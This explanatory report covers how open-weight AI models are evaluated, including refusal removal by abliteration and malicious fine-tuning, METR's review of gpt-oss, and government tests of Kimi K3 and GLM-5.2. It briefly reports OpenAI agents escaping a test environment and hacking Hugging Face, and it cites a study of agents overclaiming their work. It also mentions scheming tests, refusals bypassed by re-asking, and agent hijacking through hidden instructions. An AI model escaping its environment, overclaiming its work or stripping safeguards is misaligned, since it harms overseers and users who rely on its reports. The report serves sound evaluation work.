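# Who evaluates open-weight AI models, and what external evaluators cover

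## What open weights are and who tests them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model, which produces text and computer code by predicting what comes next, has billions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about three trillion. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer or a licensed host, and customers send requests over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

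Open weights alone do not make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also asks for a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes one. Evaluators can therefore inspect the internals of these models but can rarely check what data they were trained on.

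### Derivatives, hosts and the current state of open models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It needs far less computing than the original training, and it can add a skill or change which requests the model declines. The result is a derivative, meaning any model made by modifying a released one. People also make derivatives by merging the weights of two models or by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines. For example, reducing three trillion weights from two bytes each to half a byte shrinks the model from about six terabytes to one and a half.

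Somebody also has to host the model, which means running it on suitable hardware and passing requests to it. Moonshot hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, but now that the weights are published, a cloud company, a ministry or a well-equipped hobbyist can too. Much of the appeal of open models is that users don't have to depend on the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests both open and closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists among the benefits of open models that users can keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model to their task and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. An open model can also help legitimate users when closed models don't. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, the platform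 used a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack because, as CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported, the closed models' guardrails interfered with the work.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gave the newest dated estimate, a lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337 points, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while the leading closed model by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day for each day without a stronger open release. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open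 model, was 177 days behind.

These figures compare public releases only, and developers may have had private models at the same level earlier. The lag also varies by measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports an average lag of four months on a general index for the first part of 2026 and six to seven months for hacking skill in October. If a similar lag holds, tests of today's closed models give some warning of what anyone will be able to download within about half a year.

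### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers protect a model at two levels. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate around the model on the host's servers. They include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse, and bans for users who break the rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of what happens to each kind of safeguard as a model leaves its developer's control.

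Moonshot launched the model in late October 2026 as a hosted service only and published the weights about a week and a half later. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and reward, while keeping its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without this filtering. No outsider had verified those figures at the time, and the filtered model still outscored its predecessor. While the model was only hosted, Moonshot could also use every system-level protection, including monitoring requests, blocking accounts, fixing weaknesses and withdrawing the model.

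That changed on 4 November. An unmodified copy on a stranger's server keeps any refusals trained into the weights and any gaps in hacking skill left by data filtering. Moonshot can still monitor its own service, but not that copy. UK AISI says that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, which developers give up when they publish the weights. Its guidance on managing the risks of open models notes that developers sometimes ship a content filter with the weights, but the person running the copy can leave it out.

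Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify their copy. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and so can abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had appeared since its release in August 2025. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the safeguards researcher Stephen Casper puts the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000.

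The data filtering should last longer, because suppressing a model's refusals does not give it a skill it never learned. Further training on hacking material might, but nobody yet knows how much time, data or computing that would take. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from the US developer Thinking Machines, offers to fund work on several problems, including how fast safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more of these resources. Until that is known, Moonshot's drop of 9.5 percentage points describes only one copy of the model, before anyone has tried to reverse the drop.

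Refusals may also be weak to begin with. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026 while Moonshot was still hosting it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or simulated network attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

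### What an evaluator can ask

An evaluator can examine what a model is able to do, what it refuses to do, and how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. These require different tests, and modifying the model affects the test results differently.

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its model Inkling and divided the work among them in roughly this way, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Scale AI probed for violations of Thinking Machines' rules on misuse. Handshake AI examined conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. Apollo Research looked for sabotage, for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend) and for signs that the model can tell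 a test from ordinary use.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so UK AISI and CAISI ran the US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off when comparing them with Kimi K3. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or training. UK AISI made no special elicitation effort with the open models in its July study and warned that its results probably understate their ability slightly. Such underestimates matter more for open-weight models, because thousands of other people are free to make the effort that the evaluator did not. A measured ability is best read as a minimum for what someone could get the model to do.

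Findings about refusal apply to the tested copy of a model and to unaltered copies. If a model refused every question about nerve agents, that would be reassuring for a hosted service, but it would be little evidence of how an abliterated derivative (one modified to remove refusals) would respond.

A test by the Israeli firm A Security gives a modest example of unprompted behaviour. The firm used seven models to run a system that searches web applications for planted vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the validated vulnerabilities in every run, the best result of the seven. It also strayed most from its instructions, reporting findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, against under 2.5% for the other models. This would hardly matter to an attacker,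 but it would matter to a security team with permission to test only part of a client's network, because the model could stray into systems that the permission does not cover. Fine-tuning can also make such behaviour better or worse, so the finding can't be assumed to hold for derivatives without a new test.

### The kinds of evaluator

An external evaluator is any person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. The table lists the main kinds, which can overlap. For example, METR, a US non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tests published models on its own initiative but has also been an invited reviewer. In METR (2025), it reviewed how OpenAI had estimated how dangerous hostile fine-tuning could make gpt-oss in the worst case. The table's entries on money and publication describe the usual arrangement, but individual agreements differ.

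| Evaluator | When it gets access | What it can inspect | Who pays | Can it publish freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reviewer | Before release, at the developer's invitation | Whatever the developer shares: early access to the model, or drafts and results of internal tests | The developer or the reviewer's own funders, by agreement | Within the terms agreed with the developer |
| Government institute | Before release if the developer cooperates; otherwise at a hosted launch or on publication | Outputs of the hosted model at first, the full weights later | Taxpayers | On its own decision, though it may keep results internal |
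| Non-profit such as METR | On publication, or earlier as an invited reviewer | The full weights, plus anything a developer has shared | Donors and grant-makers | Yes for tests of published weights; less so for confidential material |
| Academic group | Usually on publication | The full weights, the model's internal workings and derivatives | Universities and research grants, some of them from developers | Yes |
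| Leaderboard | At a hosted launch or on publication | Mostly outputs, which it turns into scores | The firm or institute behind it, from customers or donors | Yes |
| Individual practitioner | Usually on publication | Any weights that the person's hardware can run, and other people's scores | The practitioner | Yes |

Evaluators who are free to publish their results do not always do so promptly. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking skill through most of 2025, but kept the work internal and disclosed the figure only with its July 2026 study. Evaluators with a right to the weights may also lack the hardware to run them. Many rent a published model from a hosting company, whose set-up affects the result. Infosecurity Magazine reports that A Security had to use a single provider for DeepSeek's model after trouble with another.

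### Access and timing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every evaluator in the table can get them without permission, but nobody can recall the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, treats this irreversibility as the basic difficulty. Evaluators therefore get their deepest access when their findings can no longer affect the decision to release. Evaluators who test a model before release depend on the developer for what they see.

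Kimi K3 illustrates the trade-off between testing a model before its weights are released and testing it thoroughly. Moonshot opened its hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so Moonshot still had time, in principle, to reconsider the release. But the hosting set-up limited the evaluators to a selection of hacking tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide. UK AISI had used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to test GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and it planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were out.

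UK AISI points out that testers who can only send requests and read replies cannot assess how modification would change a model. Modification is the risk that sets open weights apart. To assess it, testers need the weights, or at least a way to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines.

A staged release can give outsiders time to test a model before its weights are published. Thinking Machines proposes to move from a monitored service to hosted fine-tuning and then to publication, widening access only as the evidence allows. It took this approach with its next model, Inkling 2 Small, which it offered for use and fine-tuning on its own platform on 5 November 2026, with the weights to follow a week later, after external safety testing (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). During that week, outsiders could have studied some modified versions while the company could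 still withhold the weights. But a week is very little time for this, and the developer sets the schedule. Leaderboards can also score models before their weights are published. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported scores from Artificial Analysis eleven days before that model's weights appeared. Such scores measure general ability, so they do not show whether publication is safe.

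Tests after publication can still help a hospital or bank decide whether to adopt a model, help a hosting company choose which filters to add, and give network defenders some warning of the capabilities attackers now have. They can also inform the developer's decision about whether to release its next model. As Özcan and colleagues complain, developers make these release decisions alone, with no common standard to guide them. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, but within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

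## Outside review before release: the case of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI quantized most of them to just over four bits each, so a university lab or a small company could run it on a single high-end graphics processor. Before publishing, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger model, and it asked outsiders to check its method. OpenAI and METR have both published accounts of that review, including where OpenAI did not do what the reviewers asked.

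### Malicious fine-tuning as a test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes malicious fine-tuning instead. The tester trains the model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in a dangerous field, and then measures what it can do.

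OpenAI wanted to know whether such training could bring gpt-oss to the High level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, because it was not close to High in that area and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

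Any worst-case estimate depends on its threat model, which describes the attacker it assumes. OpenAI assumed someone with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do substantial further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI also used its in-house training system, which few attackers could match.

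The researchers first trained away the model's refusals by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained a biology version on biology problems and taught it to make better use of a web browser. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept the weights of these versions private.

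### Results in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned versions with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after hostile fine-tuning, it was presumably below High too. For biology, the company also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

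The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of four internal biology tests and one point above it on the fourth, which measured tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It generally outscored the other open models, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on finding errors in published laboratory protocols. Its only clear lead over them was on a new test built from 52 unpublished protocols, and gpt-oss already had that lead before the hostile training.

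The released gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer them. After the hostile training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The extra training did little to improve performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the specialised version three percentage points below o3. No model completed a multi-step attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. A model with better general skills might therefore be better at hacking without any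 special training.

Attackers can also retry. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They considered that many attempts feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but probably a deterrent for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison with other open models is uneven. The other models' true worst case is therefore higher than their scores, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little. But the estimate for gpt-oss itself may be too low. The researchers list small training sets and simple tools among their limitations, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss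 but not for its closed model o4-mini, and the two still performed about equally on biology. Restoring the data may therefore give an attacker little quick benefit, but reducing it also seems to have given little protection.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the fine-tuned biology version. On four of its question sets, the model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and, according to OpenAI, found it less reliable and less thorough overall than o3. The testing was independent, but OpenAI had trained the version being tested, so SecureBio could easily have missed any dangerous ability that OpenAI had failed to bring out.

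### How the methodology review worked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities, to review the fine-tuning method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this as a methodology review in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Reviewers examine whether a test measures what it should, whether it leaves gaps and whether the scoring and statistics support the conclusions, but they do not rerun the test. In a replication, outsiders repeat the key tests, and in a holistic review they examine the whole argument from the evidence to the decision. Methodology review costs much less than replication, but the Forum acknowledges that it cannot catch mistakes in carrying out the tests.

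OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company chose this form of review. The experiments needed infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major AI companies, so OpenAI thought outsiders would learn more by checking its work than by running their own experiments. That is plausible for a training effort on this scale. But outsiders can use the technique on some other models. CITP Blog's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a collaboration between universities, Scale, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety on models trained on DNA and protein sequences. The researchers could recover harmful knowledge that developers had tried to filter out, using common techniques that included fine-tuning.

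METR received an early draft of the OpenAI paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI had tried the method on that closed model first, and the draft contained its preliminary results. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a meeting, which OpenAI says lasted one hour, and submitted their recommendations.

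After that, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b that took the recommendations into account. It told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR then checked these answers against the published paper. This sequence gave the reviewers a chance to improve the tests before the release, but it also meant METR judged the final experiments largely from OpenAI's own description of them.

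OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, aimed to bring out dangerous abilities more fully or add evaluations, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. The time limit kept the advice practical for a company preparing a launch, but it ruled out slower work, such as a long laboratory study of whether the model helps novices. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions about mitigations, which reduce the risks that testing finds.

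METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It published the account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. METR says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but the process did lead to one material edit. METR's discussion of the criteria for High had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the paper changed on the point that most concerned METR, but they don't know how it changed.

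OpenAI sets similar terms for other outside testers. Contract excerpts it has published require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the findings.

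### What became of the recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Two of the six concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in biological protocols, and in a third METR asked OpenAI to justify using the test. METR focused on ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations. An error in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as High.

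| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did | Outcome according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Run more robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested all the models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added training data on finding errors in protocols | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing at test time | Published a plot for one biology evaluation; the paper also charts cyber scores against the number of attempts | Implemented |
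| Clarify the computing, expertise and data assumed for low-resource attackers | Described its assumed attacker in the paper, leaving cost estimates for later | Implemented |
| Report refusals before and after fine-tuning, and separate them from lack of ability | Published results for a version with only its refusals removed | Implemented |
| Set out clear criteria for classing a model as High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds but published no criteria | Partially addressed |

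The ProtocolQA correction is the best evidence that the review was useful. The earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it before release. OpenAI also credits the outside reviewers with prompting the new test built from unpublished protocols and an update to an outdated virology test.

OpenAI implemented a smaller share of the lower-priority recommendations. METR counts five of its seven recommendations on elicitation as implemented, two of six on additional evaluations and one of three requests for other information. OpenAI did not adopt the single suggestion about mitigations. The total is eight of 17, but METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine.

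Neither organisation explains the difference. One possible reason is that OpenAI lists the request for clear criteria as implemented, while METR counts it as only partially addressed. But the model card gives no separate total for METR. It reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent. METR may have taken its figure of nine from that count of highly urgent recommendations.

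OpenAI rejected three high-urgency recommendations. These presumably came from reviewers other than METR, which considers all six of its own at least partially addressed. The first was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal the other tests did not. The second was to give the model more elaborate support software in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. The third was to measure whether an open model could fill in the answers a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

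### Unpublished thresholds

A reviewer who does not know where the threshold for High lies can check whether a test is sound, but not whether the result is low enough. On the tacit-knowledge test, for example, OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the 63% scored by a strong individual expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached when their most common answers were combined. If the threshold were one of these scores, the choice between them would determine whether all of the models exceeded it or none did.

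If gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss is below High too. But OpenAI relied on the same unpublished criteria to classify o3, which METR describes as close to the threshold.

OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. There is a reasonable case for using judgement, because most of the biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and no single score shows how much a novice would gain. METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning criteria fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

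Pre-registration is supposed to stop a developer from changing its thresholds after seeing the results. To confirm that the developer hasn't done this, outsiders need to see the thresholds and know when they were set. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that this is difficult when new tests replace old ones, and suggests that developers could instead share updated thresholds with the public or with reviewers before each round of testing.

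### Questions outside METR's review

METR was asked whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were clear and whether OpenAI had gathered the evidence properly, not whether those reasons were valid. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The decision to publish remained OpenAI's, but METR's recommendations reached the Safety Advisory Group, the internal OpenAI body that reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

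The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with far less money could start from those weights, and OpenAI's estimate would no longer apply to the attacker's model. A worst-case test before release therefore covers only the modifications included in its threat model.

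Özcan and colleagues object more broadly that OpenAI's comparison with existing models is a "moving target", tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight. The last criticism is fair in the sense that no outsider had authority over the release, but outsiders did examine the evidence.

OpenAI's own account supports the point that the baseline for comparison keeps changing. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest available open model, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI compared them with its fine-tuned model itself and found them competitive. The release thus looked like a smaller step because other developers had released their models first. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little and still bring open models to a High level, so developers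 also need to consider a model's absolute risk.

### Comparable reviews of later models

The review of Inkling, a 2026 US model from Thinking Machines, was similar to that of gpt-oss. The company gave outside testers early access and also did its own fine-tuning of Inkling and Inkling-Small to simulate an attacker. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models and, where they assessed safeguards, no meaningfully weaker protection. The testers directly tested more kinds of behaviour than METR had, but their conclusion relies on the same moving baseline that Özcan and colleagues criticise in OpenAI's.

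Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also underwent outside testing before its weights were public, but those tests, run by the UK and US governments, did not include hostile fine-tuning.

*Beyond the Binary* documents large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met all four of its criteria for evaluating such models.

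## How government institutes test a downloaded model

A government institute can download a model's published weights and run its own tests, which METR could not do in its review of gpt-oss. To test a closed model, the institute needs the developer's cooperation. In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) reported in May that the US institute CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

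CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a detailed account of testing with direct access to the weights. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, made GLM-5.2 available for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, released the assessment a month later, on 17 July.

### From download to working model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud-based servers, without using Z.ai's service or any other company that hosts the model. It warns that tests through those services may give different results, especially on safeguards and security. A host can add filters, change the instructions the model receives or switch to another version. CAISI knew which weights it was testing and could keep them the same throughout because it ran its own copy.

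Running a downloaded model takes a lot of hardware, and an institute may want to pay for outside help. According to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST sought companies in February 2026 that could run newly released open-weight models for CAISI. It wanted them to set up new models quickly, check that the models were running accurately and keep no data from the tests. A host that stored the requests would have a copy of any private test questions.

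CAISI tested the FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in eight bits instead of the original sixteen, because Z.ai appeared to use the same version for its own customers. The results are therefore a fair guide to what most users get. An evaluator who wanted the highest obtainable score might have preferred the sixteen-bit version.

CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for most other settings. These covered how much text the model could take in and produce, how randomly it chose words, its standing instructions and how long it could reason before answering. An evaluator who chooses these settings without the developer's advice risks accidentally lowering the model's score, which the developer could then dismiss.

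Finally, CAISI checked the installation by reproducing scores that Z.ai had published for GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require graduate-level knowledge, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. A large shortfall on either test would have suggested a configuration error or damage from quantization. CAISI found no such shortfall, which is good evidence that the model was working properly on short questions, but weaker evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps, where small errors have more chance to accumulate.

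### How prompts and hosts change results

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to have the model explain its answer, state the exact answer briefly and give its confidence as a percentage. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. CAISI does not say why, though a clearly labelled answer is easier for an automatic grader to find.

With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three mathematics tests. The other four models in CAISI's results were within four percentage points of it on each test. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2's scores would have dropped by more than the gap between these models. Readers might then have concluded that it was the weakest at mathematics, when the test only required a different answer format.

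The choice of host can matter even when every other setting is the same. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied whether AI agents exaggerate how much of a task they have done. The agents reviewed collections of files in which the researchers had planted 15 defects, such as a payment system that stored full card numbers. The researchers ran each of two open-weight models through two hosting companies, with 50 runs per host. They used the same agent software throughout and stopped the routing service from switching hosts during a run.

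| Model | Host | Planted defects missed | Runs that opened every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Baidu | 61% | 14 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Novita | 42% | 19 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 42% | 19 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Novita | 38% | 24 of 50 |

Smyth and colleagues call the differences between hosts material. The difference for Qwen is small enough to be chance, but the 19-point gap for DeepSeek is harder to attribute to chance, even though several defects in the same run aren't fully independent tests. The researchers did not isolate a cause, but hosts can run a model at different precisions, limit how much text it can hold or use different software. A hospital that chose DeepSeek-V4-Flash based on one host's results could get noticeably worse work from another.

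CAISI likewise reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely reason is differences in instructions, agent software and computing budget. A model's score is therefore most useful when compared with scores that the same evaluator obtained for other models using the same set-up.

### Benchmarks, budgets and comparison models

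CAISI reports GLM-5.2's results on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. Most are public, so other people can repeat the tests, but a developer may have trained its model on the questions, deliberately or not. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. In that test, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI runs the result against hidden test cases.

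ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Scoring uses 16 capability flags, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution). A model's score is the percentage of available flags it captures.

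On tasks that required several steps, the models ran as agents in Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI maintains. CAISI gave them equal budgets of weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. A run with 500,000 output tokens and 13.5 million input tokens, one million of them new, would use one million weighted tokens, the limit for PortBench. Equal budgets are fair in one sense, but they disadvantage models that need more text to reach the same answer.

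CAISI ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through cloud services, with their system-level safeguards disabled for the capability tests. The table gives the main scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
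| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was close to the closed models in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, but far behind on PortBench and in hacking. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI accepts that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it was released, but found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

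Ordinary customers can't use the closed models with those safeguards disabled, so someone planning an attack might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a closed model with a much higher score. CAISI did not remove the refusal behavior built into any model's weights. Refusals did not lower GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to check for them.

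CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, they took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against the closed US models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI tried only prompting, and anyone with the weights can remove refusals, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as these safeguard results suggest.

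### The item response scale

CAISI combines the nine scores to estimate how far one model is behind another overall. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, based on which tasks each model gets right and wrong.

The probability *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ (theta) and the task's difficulty δ (delta):

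*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). CAISI stretches the scale so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If *A* is the model's ability and *D* the task's difficulty in points, then:

odds = 10^((*A* − *D*) / 400)

A gain of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of one to one, a model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.2 to one, or a chance of about 76%. The same gain raises a 10% chance on a harder task to about 26%, and a 90% chance on an easier task to about 97%.

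CAISI (2026) used this scale to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so the gap between those two models is close to the one in the worked example. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By the formula, if DeepSeek V4 Pro can solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

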